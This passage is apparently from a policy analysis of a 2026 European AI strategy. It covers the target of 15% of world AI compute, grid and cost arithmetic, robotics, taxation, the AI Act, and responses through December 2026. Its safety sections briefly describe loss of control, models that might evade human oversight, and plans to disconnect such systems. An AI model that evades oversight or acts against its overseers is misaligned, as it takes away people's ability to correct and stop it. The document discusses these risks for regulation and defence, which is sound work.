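The figures also define "Europe" differently. The "just under 5%" is for the EU, without Britain and Norway. Nič includes both countries in another comparison, in which a single data centre campus in Malaysia, due for completion this year, will have about a third of Europe's capacity. Two American sites, one in Texas and one in Indiana, together exceed the European total. *Europe 2031* also counts Britain and Norway. It cites a share of 6% to 7% for early 2025 and estimates that this has since fallen to about 5%. The definition matters because much of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries, and a data centre in Norway would help Europe reach 15% without raising the EU's share.

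### Why tripling the share takes far more than tripling capacity

If the world's AI computing capacity is 1 today and G in 2030, Europe has 0.05 today and needs 0.15G by 2030. Its capacity therefore has to grow by a factor of 0.15G / 0.05, which is 3G. Europe has to add 0.15G − 0.05 while the world adds G − 1, so Europe's share of all new capacity has to be (0.15G − 0.05) / (G − 1).

| World growth (G) | Europe's growth (3G) | Europe's share of new capacity |
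|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 times | 25% |
| 4 | 12 times | 18% |
| 10 | 30 times | 16% |
| 39 | 117 times | 15% |

Stanciuc described the target as building three times what exists today, but added that the global total keeps climbing. Three times would be enough only if the world total did not grow (G = 1), which would require the rest of the world to lose as much capacity as Europe gained.

The Commission's goal of tripling the EU's data centre capacity, which covers all kinds of data centres, can cause the same confusion. If Europe's AI compute tripled while the world's grew tenfold, Europe's share would fall from 5% to 1.5%.

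Recent growth rates suggest how large G is likely to be. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2026, it will be 39 times larger at the end of 2030.

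Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. *Europe 2031* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Its May draft, which used a forecast by the AI Futures Project, gave 300 gigawatts for 2030. G is therefore 10 when measured in gigawatts.

The two measures give very different totals, but under either one Europe would have to host about one in every six gigawatts the world adds. Countries outside the US, including China, received only 22% of new compute in the first half of 2026, so Europe would need most of that share or some of the compute that now goes to the US.

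### The target in gigawatts and euros

Five per cent of 30 gigawatts is 1.5 gigawatts, and 15% of 300 is 45, so Europe would have to add about 43.5 gigawatts in five years. The strategy probably relies on the same world forecast as Schnitzer or a similar one, because Schnitzer also gives 45 gigawatts for Europe.

Companies have announced much less capacity than the target requires. Using a database of existing and planned sites, *Europe 2031* projects that Europe will have around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. That would raise Europe's share to 8% in 2028, before it falls back to just above 5%. In the paper's more ambitious scenario, Europe reaches 15% in 2031, a year after the strategy's target date.

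Europe may also be starting from further behind. In the same forecast, the world's capacity is now growing about 2.2-fold a year and would reach 66 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Europe's 2 gigawatts would then be 3% of the total. The database may be missing some sites, but it includes projects that may never open.

A planned German data centre gives a rough check on Schnitzer's estimate of €1.3 trillion, or €29 billion per gigawatt. *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, intends to spend up to €5.6 billion on a site near Rostock with an initial capacity of 240 megawatts. That is about €23 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate 43.5 gigawatts would cost about €1 trillion. The two estimates are close enough to make "over a trillion euros" believable.

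The world forecast is less certain than the cost per gigawatt. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres, not just those for AI, to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, Kapoor reports. That is an average load of 108 gigawatts. Three hundred gigawatts of AI data centres running at full power would use 2,628 terawatt-hours. Data centres rarely run at full power all year, but that alone cannot explain the gap, so either the agency's forecast is far too low or the 300-gigawatt forecast behind the 45 gigawatts is far too high. If the agency is right, Europe could reach 15% with perhaps a third of the construction.

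A target expressed as a share of the world's AI computing is hard for grid planners to use, because the number of gigawatts Europe needs to meet it depends on how much companies build elsewhere, such as in Texas or the Gulf. Governments could set a range in gigawatts and adjust it each year as new data come in.

### Grid connections and permits

New data centres need a grid connection, and in the most popular locations the grid is full. Agora Energiewende's *Easing Data Centre Integration in Europe* (2026) puts the longest waits for a connection at seven to ten years. A company that joined such a queue at the end of 2026 would get power between 2033 and 2036, well after the 2030 target. Dublin, Amsterdam and Frankfurt already limit new data centres, and Ember's *Grids for data centres* describes Dublin's restriction as a de facto moratorium until 2028.

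The size of the sites is part of the problem. Ember, an energy think tank, reports that applications to Terna, the Italian grid operator, average more than 140 megawatts. A developer can build a site that large much faster than a grid operator can build the lines and substations to supply it.

The strategy proposes reusing the grid connections of old industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland, where a data centre could skip most of the wait. Europe would need about 44 one-gigawatt sites to meet the whole target this way. The *Europe 2031* forecast makes the same proposal but does not count how many such sites exist. Other industries may also want these sites, since a steelmaker that replaces coal with electricity needs a large grid connection. interface's *From Chips to Grids* warns that very large data centres in congested parts of the grid could hold back other electrification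 projects and raise costs for the whole system.

Agora Energiewende recommends flexible connection agreements, under which a data centre is connected sooner in return for using less electricity when the grid is most stressed. A site that shut down completely for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its operating time. That loss is small compared with the benefit of opening several years earlier, although a company that promises uninterrupted service would need batteries, generators or spare capacity elsewhere to cover those hours. Of all the remedies, this one best fits the strategy's timetable because data centres can connect before new power lines are built.

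Permits are a separate obstacle. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposes an EU law that would require every member state to create special compute zones, with common rules for AI data centres, energy infrastructure and security. The draft Cloud and AI Development Act contains a similar idea. A zone can shorten the paperwork but helps little if the local grid is full, so governments should choose zones where power is available. *Feeding the beast* (2026), from the EU's foreign policy research institute (EUISS), also recommends matching AI infrastructure to the energy supply.

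Companies are already planning data centres farther from Europe's major cities, in search of cheaper land and electricity and faster connections. According to Reuters figures cited by Kapoor, the average European data centre planned for 2026 to 2028 is 175 kilometres from a major city, compared with 46 kilometres for those completed between 2022 and 2025.

### How much does the price of electricity matter?

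Europe's cheap power comes mainly from hydroelectric dams in the Nordic countries, nuclear plants in France and solar farms in Spain and Portugal. *Europe 2031* forecasts that France will have 37% of Europe's AI compute by 2031, with Norway and Germany at 9% each. Germany's share suggests that the price of power is not the only factor in where compute is built.

*Tomorrow's market today*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, compares the price of electricity with the income from renting out AI servers and concludes that Europe should invest in AI compute. In 2025 a megawatt-hour of electricity cost about $95 (€83) on Europe's wholesale markets. With that electricity, a server with the newest AI chips could earn about $8,540 in rental income at Amazon's list prices, roughly 90 times the electricity's cost.

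The comparison exaggerates the profit. A one-gigawatt site that ran all year at those prices would take in about €65 billion, more than twice what it cost to build. Actual revenue would be lower because large customers pay much less than list price, some chips stand idle, and cooling uses some of the power. The rent also has to cover the cost of the chips, which are by far the largest expense.

If the owner instead received a tenth of Amazon's list price, revenue would be about €6.5 billion a year. The €29 billion site in the Polish example has €20 billion of chips that last five years and €9 billion of buildings and equipment that last twenty. With electricity at €83 per megawatt-hour and interest at 5%, it costs about €6.6 billion a year, before staff and taxes. The owner would roughly break even at that price and could earn a great deal at higher prices. The economic case still holds,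 but it depends on computing power staying scarce, and its margin is much smaller than a factor of 90 implies.

By the same calculation, speed matters more than cheap power. Cutting the price of electricity by a third would save the owner about €240 million a year. Opening a year earlier would bring in €6.5 billion of revenue a year sooner, from chips that are already losing value. A region with fast grid connections and average electricity prices may therefore be more attractive than one with cheap power and a long queue.

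The ECFR figures also support the case for owning data centres rather than only hosting them. A country that supplies only land and electricity earns the €83, plus some tax and wages. Most of the rest goes to the chips' owner and manufacturer.

### Who would supply the chips and the money?

*Europe 2031* argues that the industry is already producing AI chips at close to its maximum, so data centres in Europe would take chips from elsewhere and leave the world total much the same. It expects about 700 of ASML's most advanced lithography machines to be in use by 2031. If half their output went into AI chips, they could make enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts of computing between 2026 and 2031, only slightly more than the 373 gigawatts in the forecast. Shortages of memory and packaging could reduce the supply further.

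In the ambitious scenario, about nine percentage points of Europe's gain come from the American share, 1.5 from China's, and a small amount from other countries. The people who would have to agree to this are mostly American executives. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies could also build elsewhere. Announced projects in six countries, including the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Brazil, add up to almost 24 gigawatts, more than the total expected for Europe in 2031.

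Europe's public money would cover only a small part of the target. The seven planned AI gigafactories would hold at most 600,000 chips. At about two kilowatts each, these would draw 1.2 gigawatts, less than 3% of the target. Spread over 2027 to 2030, €1.3 trillion comes to €325 billion a year, or 1.8% of the EU's output.

American companies could finance more of it. Semafor put US tech firms' 2025 spending, most of it on AI infrastructure, at more than $400 billion, and Epoch AI later described AI investment as approaching $1 trillion a year. One sixth of $1 trillion would bring Europe about $170 billion a year, around half of what it needs. To meet the target, Europe would therefore have to attract a much larger share while total investment keeps rising. If investors lost confidence, Europe might still reach 15% of a smaller total, but companies would have less reason to build abroad.

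Europe's existing data centres may be a cheaper source of capacity. *Europe is hungry for AI data centres* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a study that found some facilities running at half capacity, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Europe's AI dreams exceed its grid* argues for better use of existing resources. This could help early on, but even doubling the output of all 2 gigawatts would leave Europe more than 40 gigawatts short.

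### What would the neighbours get?

The Rostock data centre will create about 120 permanent jobs and use as much electricity as 600,000 households. At the same ratio, the 43.5 gigawatts of data centres that Europe needs would create about 22,000 permanent jobs and use as much electricity as 109 million households. Construction would employ many more people for a few years. Kapoor, writing in Social Europe, concludes that the traditional bargain, in which the public pays for infrastructure and gets mass employment in return, no longer works.

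He does not oppose the Rostock project. It is supposed to run on renewable electricity in normal operation and recirculate its cooling water, and its waste heat could warm homes in the city. The strategy's supporters can reply that jobs inside the building are the wrong measure, because the purpose is to secure computing power and access to models for the whole economy. That is a fair answer for a national government, but it is less persuasive to a town that gets the noise and the substation while the benefits go to firms and ministries elsewhere. A share of the tax revenue or cheap heating would probably help more than an argument about sovereignty.

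Households worry about their bills, and a data centre may compete for scarce grid capacity with a housing development or a factory that wants to electrify. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, lists fair allocation of capacity as one of the challenges for grid planning. The International Energy Agency expected data centres to account for only about 10% of the growth in EU electricity demand up to 2030, but the target implies far more. Forty-five gigawatts at full power would use 394 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as all the world's data centres used in 2024.

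A large new customer that pays its full share of grid costs can lower everyone else's bills, because it spreads the fixed costs over more electricity. Governments that offer a discount to attract a data centre lose some of this benefit, because someone else has to cover the difference. Kapoor wants developers to help pay for grid expansion and add renewable generation, and he wants researchers and smaller firms to have access to publicly supported computing.

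Building this quickly makes the environmental damage harder to offset. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Revealed*, analysed thousands of European projects and found that the plans could raise data centres' electricity use tenfold and cancel out gains from renewable energy. Many of those projects may never open, but meeting the target would require most of the AI projects among them and many more.

EU law already regulates some of this. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report the energy and water use of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Data centres above one megawatt must reuse their waste heat unless operators can show that this is technically or economically unfeasible. The EU is also planning a rating system to make the expansion greener, according to Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026). None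 of these rules limits the sector's total electricity use or determines who gets a grid connection first.

The remaining objection is that the 15% would count every data centre in Europe, whoever owns it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it. If an American company built 10 gigawatts of data centres in Spain and rented all the capacity to customers in California, Europe would be closer to its target, but no European firm would have gained any computing power.

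Supporters reply that the host would have some influence even over a foreign owner, but only a compute-for-access contract would secure that influence. Science|Business reports that under the draft Cloud and AI Development Act, the more sensitive a public-sector use is, the more sovereign the cloud or AI service would have to be. A foreign-owned data centre could therefore count towards the 15% but be unable to handle a ministry's most sensitive work. A second target, for the computing power that Europeans own or have a contractual right to use, would more directly measure progress towards the strategy's goal.

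## The proposals on economic strength and safety

Hosting foreign-owned data centres would still leave most of the income from AI abroad. The strategy's second pillar, on economic strength, is meant to address this. The third pillar, on safety, covers risks from AI. The home page of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* lists three: AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems.

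### Testing and safety technology

The authors want Europe to lead the market for testing and safety technology. Firms in this market test models for dangerous abilities before release, or sell software that monitors an AI agent and stops it when it oversteps its instructions. Europe's advantage is that the AI Act creates demand by requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them.

Much of the supply of AI safety expertise is American. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, to help its regulators recognise models that might evade human oversight. FAR.AI, another Berkeley non-profit, won a contract from the AI Office to research ways to prevent the use of AI to help produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (FAR.AI, 2026). These contracts suggest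 that European firms are still some way from leading the market.

### Robotics

Part B of the strategy contains a long study of robotics. Conventional factory robots repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same seam on every car. General-purpose robots use advanced AI models to interpret camera images and instructions and work out their own movements. They could take over jobs where the objects or their positions vary.

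China accounts for 51% of the world's yearly industrial robot installations, according to Allianz's *No country for old robots*. It installed about 276,000 in 2023, three times as many as Europe. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* page on robotics therefore overstates Europe's position when it describes Europe as leading the global robotics revolution. The page cites over 90,000 industrial robots installed in Europe in 2023 and more than 400 European producers of service robots.

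Installation figures also count robots by who buys them, regardless of who makes them. Science|Business' *Robotics should drive Europe’s resilience strategy* (2026) argues that Europe's market share is shrinking and that ownership of key companies has moved abroad. For example, the Chinese appliance maker Midea took over Germany's KUKA in 2017, and the Swiss company ABB agreed in October 2025 to sell its robot business to SoftBank of Japan.

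Europe's position in general-purpose robots looks worse. Chancellor Friedrich Merz visited the Chinese company Unitree, whose humanoid robots did backflips and twirled nunchucks for him. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), where the strategy's Research Lead Anton Leicht works, says Merz was impressed but should have been scared, because Europe is far behind in what will probably be a transformative technology. Acrobatics don't prove that a robot can handle unfamiliar parts reliably for a whole shift, but China's many automated factories give its companies more places to learn how to build one that can.

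European manufacturers can offer something similar on a smaller scale. The internet has a lot of text for training language models but far less data on how robots move and what goes wrong, so access to working factories is valuable. GRAIL, a European project, is developing what it calls the first European foundation model for robotics, a single model that can control different machines, from industrial arms to humanoids. It plans to test the model on more than ten types of robot in at least five industries, including cars, aerospace and steel.

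In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered a German government agreement with Nvidia sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. They thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications of AI. Robotics could also become dependent on foreign suppliers. If a German robot needs an American model to plan its movements, the supplier could stop it from working. A smaller model that runs on the robot would avoid this, provided it is good enough for the job. Bracy reports in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* that robotics has since gained support in Brussels.

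### Who would tax the income from AI?

EU governments raise about half their tax revenue from labour, including social contributions, so AI that replaces workers could leave them short of money even while companies prosper. Suppose a French company pays €50,000 a year to employ an accountant, and €20,000 of that goes to the state. An American AI service then does the same work for €10,000. The company's profit rises by €40,000, on which it pays 25% corporate tax. The state now receives €10,000, half as much as before, and may have to pay unemployment benefit as well.

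Now suppose the supplier raises its price to €40,000 after the company has dismissed its accountants and reorganised its work. The company's extra profit falls to €10,000, the state receives €2,500, and most of what used to be a French salary goes to the US. If the supplier were European, a European government could tax its profit, and more of the rest would go to European staff and shareholders.

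Governments could also tax the use of AI instead of profits, but Washington has already threatened tariffs over the digital services taxes that France and other countries charge. The proposals don't cover how to distribute the gains from AI, so this pillar is mainly about where the income arises. According to *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (Gaveas, 2026), von der Leyen did receive proposals to reform taxation and the welfare state on 30 November, in a report by the EU's envoy for industrial AI.

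A serious objection is that Europe doesn't need to lead these industries. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe can gain most from sound regulation and from adopting the best AI available worldwide, rather than from developing its own. The essay appeared seven months before the strategy and criticises the Commission's plans, but its point about adoption applies here too, because the strategy leaves adoption outside its scope.

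The best reply is that adoption makes firms more productive but doesn't guarantee that they keep the gains. In the example, the French company kept most of the saving only until its supplier raised the price. Buying from abroad therefore works well when many suppliers compete, as they may for robot arms. Public support for European producers is easier to justify where one or two foreign companies could otherwise set the terms.

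### What the AI Act already requires

The safety pillar starts from dangers that EU rules already cover. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The strategy's home page lists three of these.

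Developers that follow the code have to assess these risks before release, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and keep checking afterwards. They also have to report serious incidents, within two days if a model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

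Two of the strategy's main contributors helped write the code. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce systemic risk, and Privitera was one of its vice-chairs. It would be surprising if they wanted to loosen these rules. None of the recommendations under that trend would change the Act, which suggests that the authors saw other steps as more urgent, though they might still want to change some clauses.

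The proposals mostly add work for governments. According to the paper's summary, EU institutions and member states should build technical expertise, harden critical infrastructure, and prepare for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks from AI. The AI Act puts duties on the companies that make powerful models, but it doesn't fix old software in places such as hospitals.

### Measures against the three threats

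Protecting a hospital or power grid against cyberattacks means finding and repairing software flaws, separating office computers from the systems that run the equipment, and keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. Operators have to do most of this themselves. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires operators in essential sectors to manage cyber risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident.

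The European Commission had also presented its own plan by then, the *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. ENISA was to issue guidance on AI-enabled attacks by the end of September 2026, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The centre warned that inconsistent rules for accessing and evaluating models could slow the delivery of useful tools to defenders.

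Funding is the plan's weak point. The Record reports that the plan's examples of public investment are €200 million from two EU programmes and €100 million from a defence technology fund. Together that is about what Meta was expected to spend on capital investment in a single day of 2026. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to build frontier models, but defence costs less. The €300 million would pay for 3,000 security engineers for a year at €100,000 each, and a small hospital needs people like them to get much use out of security guidance.

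Preventing biological attacks requires barriers at several stages. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and filter its answers, and FAR.AI's research is meant to help the AI Office with the rules on this kind of misuse. These safeguards are weaker in open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. The Centre for Future Generations therefore recommends funding research on hardening models so that developers can release them openly with less risk. An attacker would also need materials and a laboratory. The Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would make sellers of risky synthetic DNA screen their orders, which would help prevent attacks regardless of which AI model the attacker used. Better disease surveillance would help against both attacks and natural outbreaks.

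Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. According to EU procurement records quoted by The Irish Times, this "may result in large-scale safety or security threats". METR's contract should help regulators recognise the warning signs, but governments also need to decide how to respond to them. Someone must have the authority to order a data centre to disconnect a system, and the data centre's operator must be able to do so without shutting down a hospital that relies on the same site. Such plans become more important if Europe triples its share of the world's AI computing, because more of these systems would then run in Europe.

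The AI Act does less to regulate models that a company uses only inside its offices in California. The Act's duties largely depend on whether the company has placed the model on the EU market, and a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before release.

### Technical expertise in government

Most of these measures need officials who understand the technology, hence the authors' call for leading AI experts in EU institutions.

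The European Commission already gets outside advice. Its Expert Forum on Frontier AI first met in April 2026 and, according to the Commission, discussed how Europe could build frontier AI and how it could better "access, choose, control and benefit from" any frontier model. Those topics are close to the strategy's own agenda. But a forum that meets occasionally cannot examine a new model on the day of its release, and contractors such as METR also work with the companies whose models they assess. Permanent staff could run tests themselves and judge the quality of contractors' work.

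Hiring the specialists would be difficult because EU institutions pay according to fixed grades, while leading AI companies pay their best researchers many times as much. Even at €300,000 each, a hundred specialists would cost only €30 million a year, a thousandth of the cost of the gigafactory scheme. Parliament and the Council would have to agree to any change in the EU's staff regulations, so national governments with more flexible pay rules could probably act first.

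### Can Europe enforce safety rules on models it needs?

The two halves of the strategy conflict here. The AI Office's strongest power is to take a model off the European market, which would do to European customers what the American government did in June. The more hospitals and grid operators depend on a model for their own defence, the less its developer will believe the threat to remove it.

Supporters can reply that the Commission has milder options, such as a large fine, which hurts the developer without cutting off its customers. Companies also tend to test a model once for a worldwide release, so European requirements can improve safety elsewhere without anyone withdrawing a model. DNA screening, disease surveillance and better-protected infrastructure do not depend on any developer's cooperation.

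This reply is convincing for cyber and biological attacks, where Europe can reduce the damage even if a dangerous model gets out. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because developers take the most important precautions inside their laboratories, often before a European regulator has seen the model. Europe would need the American government's help to supervise those precautions.

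## October to December 2026: later warnings and the Commission's response

In her State of the Union speech two days after the strategy appeared, Ursula von der Leyen took a similar view of Europe's place in frontier AI. Two more appeals followed, an open letter from entrepreneurs and scientists in October and a plan from the Commission's own adviser on industrial AI at the end of November. By early December the Commission had promised to review the plan.

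### How officials and commentators responded

The first news reports on *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* mostly repeated its main demands and named the people behind it. Nič's Czech commentary also discussed its premises. The German digital ministry's statement that week was about calls to pause AI development, so it doesn't show what the ministry thought of the paper's recommendations.

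Von der Leyen gave her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September. Parliament's research service describes the speech as a way to hold the Commission accountable for the past year and its plans for the next (EPRS, 2026). In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) report her argument that Europe doesn't have to develop frontier technology to be among "the ones who draw the greatest value from it". They call this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission considered European AI essential to the continent's future independence.

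Her new position is close to the strategy's, which also favours foreign frontier models over an underfunded European project. But under the strategy, Europe can rely on foreign models only if it has guaranteed access to them. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists three AI initiatives from the speech, none of which would guarantee access. The Commission would bring the main frontier developers together, work with partner countries on model testing and early warning, and present industrial AI projects in November.

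The resemblance is weak evidence that the strategy influenced her. Officials prepare such a speech over weeks, and she had already appointed an envoy for industrial AI in June. Her November call for €500 billion, partly for European frontier models, doesn't strictly contradict the speech, because Europe could want such models without needing to lead. But the call makes it harder to tell which approach she would choose if there were not enough money for both.

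Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, focused on another passage, in which von der Leyen said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on AI that improves itself, and that Europe should help them "pace the frontier". Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the speech copied Dario Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale. Risto Uuk, who had also criticised *Europe 2031*, found von der Leyen unusually direct about the risks, but thought the speech lacked clear red lines and an explanation of what Europe would do if nobody could show that an AI system was under human control.

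A slowdown would give Europe more time to build data centres and negotiate contracts. But the Commission only offered to host a discussion, and the leading developers are American. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface thought the invitation showed that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier AI. She warned that Europe would need enough expertise in models and hardware to keep any advantage in applying them.

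The part of the speech most useful to the strategy was about electricity. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) promised proposals for faster permits and called for quicker grid connections. She said Europe had installed more than 80 gigawatts of renewable capacity in the previous year and that six times as much (about 480 gigawatts) was waiting for a connection. Faster work on the grid would also help data centres, and Europe would benefit from it even if AI progress stalled.

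### The open letter of 15 October

The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) is an open letter to the EU's 27 national leaders and the presidents of the European Council and the Commission. The group took its name from a plan to unite 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, one of each for every member state, but the letter has 59 signers. Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026), published five weeks after the letter's date, names Philippe Aghion, Yann LeCun, and the chief executives of Lovable and the AI voice company ElevenLabs as signers.

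Aghion and Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, also sit on the strategy's Senior Expert Council, so the two appeals are not fully independent. LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, backs the letter even though he has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. His support suggests that a person can want Europe to spend much more on AI without expecting the current technology to transform society by 2030.

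The signers set out five priorities:

- **Simpler rules.** The EU should turn its review of digital laws into binding simplification. It should also create a "28th regime", a single set of company rules that a firm could use in every member state in place of 27 national ones, and treat employee stock options alike everywhere.
- **Growing companies.** Pension funds and insurers should put more of Europeans' savings into funds for growing firms. Governments should buy European technology, and researchers and start-ups should get easier access to data.
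- **Investment.** The next long-term budget should reserve money for AI. Until then, the EU should direct its existing IT budgets towards European AI providers.
- **Research institutions.** The EU and its member states should jointly fund elite AI institutes, modelled on centres such as the ELLIS Institutes, which belong to a European network for machine learning research.
- **A strategy to compete.** Europe should no longer be satisfied with regulating technology that others invent.

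Many signers run or found companies, and several of these measures would bring companies like theirs customers, capital or lower costs. That is a reason to check their claims, but they also know better than most officials why start-ups move to California.

Simplification is the most disputed of the five. The signers call the Commission's first Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws, a welcome start. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had teamed up with the technology industry to deregulate while claiming that guardrails were important. Both could be right about different rules, since letting a company register once for all of Europe has little to do with safety, while weakening AI developers' duties could directly affect it.

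### Why the EU budget sets a deadline

The signers warn that anything left out of the 2028–2034 budget "will not exist before 2035". The long-term budget caps each broad category of spending for each year, and the EU's yearly budgets have to stay within those limits. The EU also has to balance its budget, so it can't run a deficit to meet a new need, as a national government can.

Suppose the Commission wants another €10 billion for AI computing in 2030. It can look for unspent money or take some from another programme, whose recipients will object. If that isn't enough, the EU has to raise its spending limits, which needs the agreement of all 27 governments and the consent of Parliament. Any one government can refuse or ask for something in return.

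In 2023 the Commission asked for €10 billion of new money for strategic technologies, including AI, but in February 2024 national leaders agreed to €1.5 billion, all of it for defence. Nobody had planned the gigafactories when the EU settled its current budget in 2020, yet the Commission found a fifth of the EU's share of their cost in that budget. The rest has to wait for the next one.

"Will not exist" is therefore too strong, but it is nearly true for large sums. The main exception is emergency borrowing. In 2025 the EU took about two months to approve SAFE, a scheme of up to €150 billion in defence loans to member states. Governments could set up a similar scheme for data centres or cyber defence, but they would first have to agree that AI was as urgent as the threat from Russia, and they would have to repay the loans. Member states can also spend their own money at any time, which is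 easier for Germany than for a small or heavily indebted country.

The deadline is less fixed than the signers suggest. The new budget has to start in January 2028, and EU negotiations often end late. Leaders agreed on the current budget in July 2020, and Parliament approved it that December, about two weeks before it took effect. A similar schedule would put the real deadline in the second half of 2027. If the talks overran, the limits for 2027 would continue to apply, but new programmes would probably start late. It still makes sense to lobby early, because adding money for AI becomes harder once governments have divided up the total.

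The signers want a dedicated amount for AI within the research programme and the European Competitiveness Fund, a proposed fund for industry and technology. They name no figure and ask only for a scale "visible from Washington and Beijing". In July 2025 the Commission proposed a total budget of almost €2 trillion over seven years, including just over €50 billion for digital technology within the Competitiveness Fund. At Schnitzer's figure of €29 billion per gigawatt, the digital technology money would pay for fewer than two gigawatts of data centres, while the strategy's target requires more than 40.

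The budget deadline matters mainly for research institutes, the gigafactories and specialists in EU institutions, since private companies would have to finance most of the data centres anyway. Von der Leyen said in her State of the Union address that a modern budget needs new "own resources", revenue that goes directly to the EU, as customs duties do. Without such revenue, more money for AI would mean higher national contributions or less money for farmers and poorer regions.

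### The Snabe blueprint

The third appeal came from Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive who chairs the German industrial company Siemens. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, his task is to advise von der Leyen and Virkkunen on industrial AI, including data centres and the chip supply chain. He was to deliver a report in March 2027. Because AI was moving so fast, he instead gave von der Leyen a "blueprint" with initial recommendations on 30 November, which was open to public comment.

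Snabe thinks Europe is far behind the US and China in developing AI but can still gain a great deal from using it. He gives Europe 12 to 18 months to create momentum, which means until some time between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that he proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the first 12 months. Those steps would therefore end at the earlier of the two dates. Because the deadline is a judgement about momentum, nobody will be able to say exactly when Europe has missed it.

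On technology, the blueprint recommends that Europe raise its share of the world's AI compute to 15% by 2030, set up a chip design house, and develop its own language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity.

A chip design house designs chips and pays another company to manufacture them, as Nvidia does with TSMC. A design house costs far less than a factory and could reduce Europe's dependence on American designers, but the chips might still come from Taiwan. Developing a chip would also take time. SiPearl, a French company founded in 2019 to design processors for European supercomputers, finished its first design years later than planned. A design house founded in 2027 would probably need until at least 2030 to supply a competitive AI chip in large numbers, since customers also need software that runs on it.

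Building Snabe's language and industrial models is a more modest aim than matching OpenAI or Anthropic. The cybersecurity model would be most useful as a fallback if an American supplier withheld its own.

The other recommendations are mostly about using AI in six sectors: health, transport, advanced manufacturing, agriculture and food, defence and space, and robotics. All but robotics were on the Commission's list from the September speech. The blueprint warns that, without European AI for robots, Europe's factories will depend on foreign models and platforms, Bracy reports. It suggests that robotics could become as important to Europe as the car industry. In health, it estimates a shortage of about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives, and proposes robots for moving supplies and helping to lift patients. These robots would free staff for other work but would not replace the missing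 doctors.

To speed up adoption, Snabe wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. Certification could save hospitals from testing every product themselves, but a carelessly issued certificate would be dangerous because hundreds of hospitals might rely on it.

Much of this fills a gap in the strategy, which left out adoption and military AI. Snabe has an interest in the result, since Siemens sells factory automation and industrial software. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the blueprint on the day it appeared and asked for concrete implementation. Its members have a similar interest, since they would sell much of what European factories and hospitals would buy.

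### Did the 15% target come from the strategy?

The blueprint and the strategy both set a target of going from under 5% of the world's AI compute to 15% by 2030. The strategy came out eleven weeks earlier and received wide coverage, so Snabe or his staff could easily have taken the number from it, but that isn't enough to show that they did.

*Europe 2031* had already called for 15% in June, and two of its authors also worked on the strategy. Snabe could have used that paper, or spoken to someone who had contributed to it or to the strategy. The shared starting figure doesn't show whether he did, because estimates of just under 5% go back to Epoch AI's public data. The target year doesn't show it either, since all ten of his initiatives have goals for 2030.

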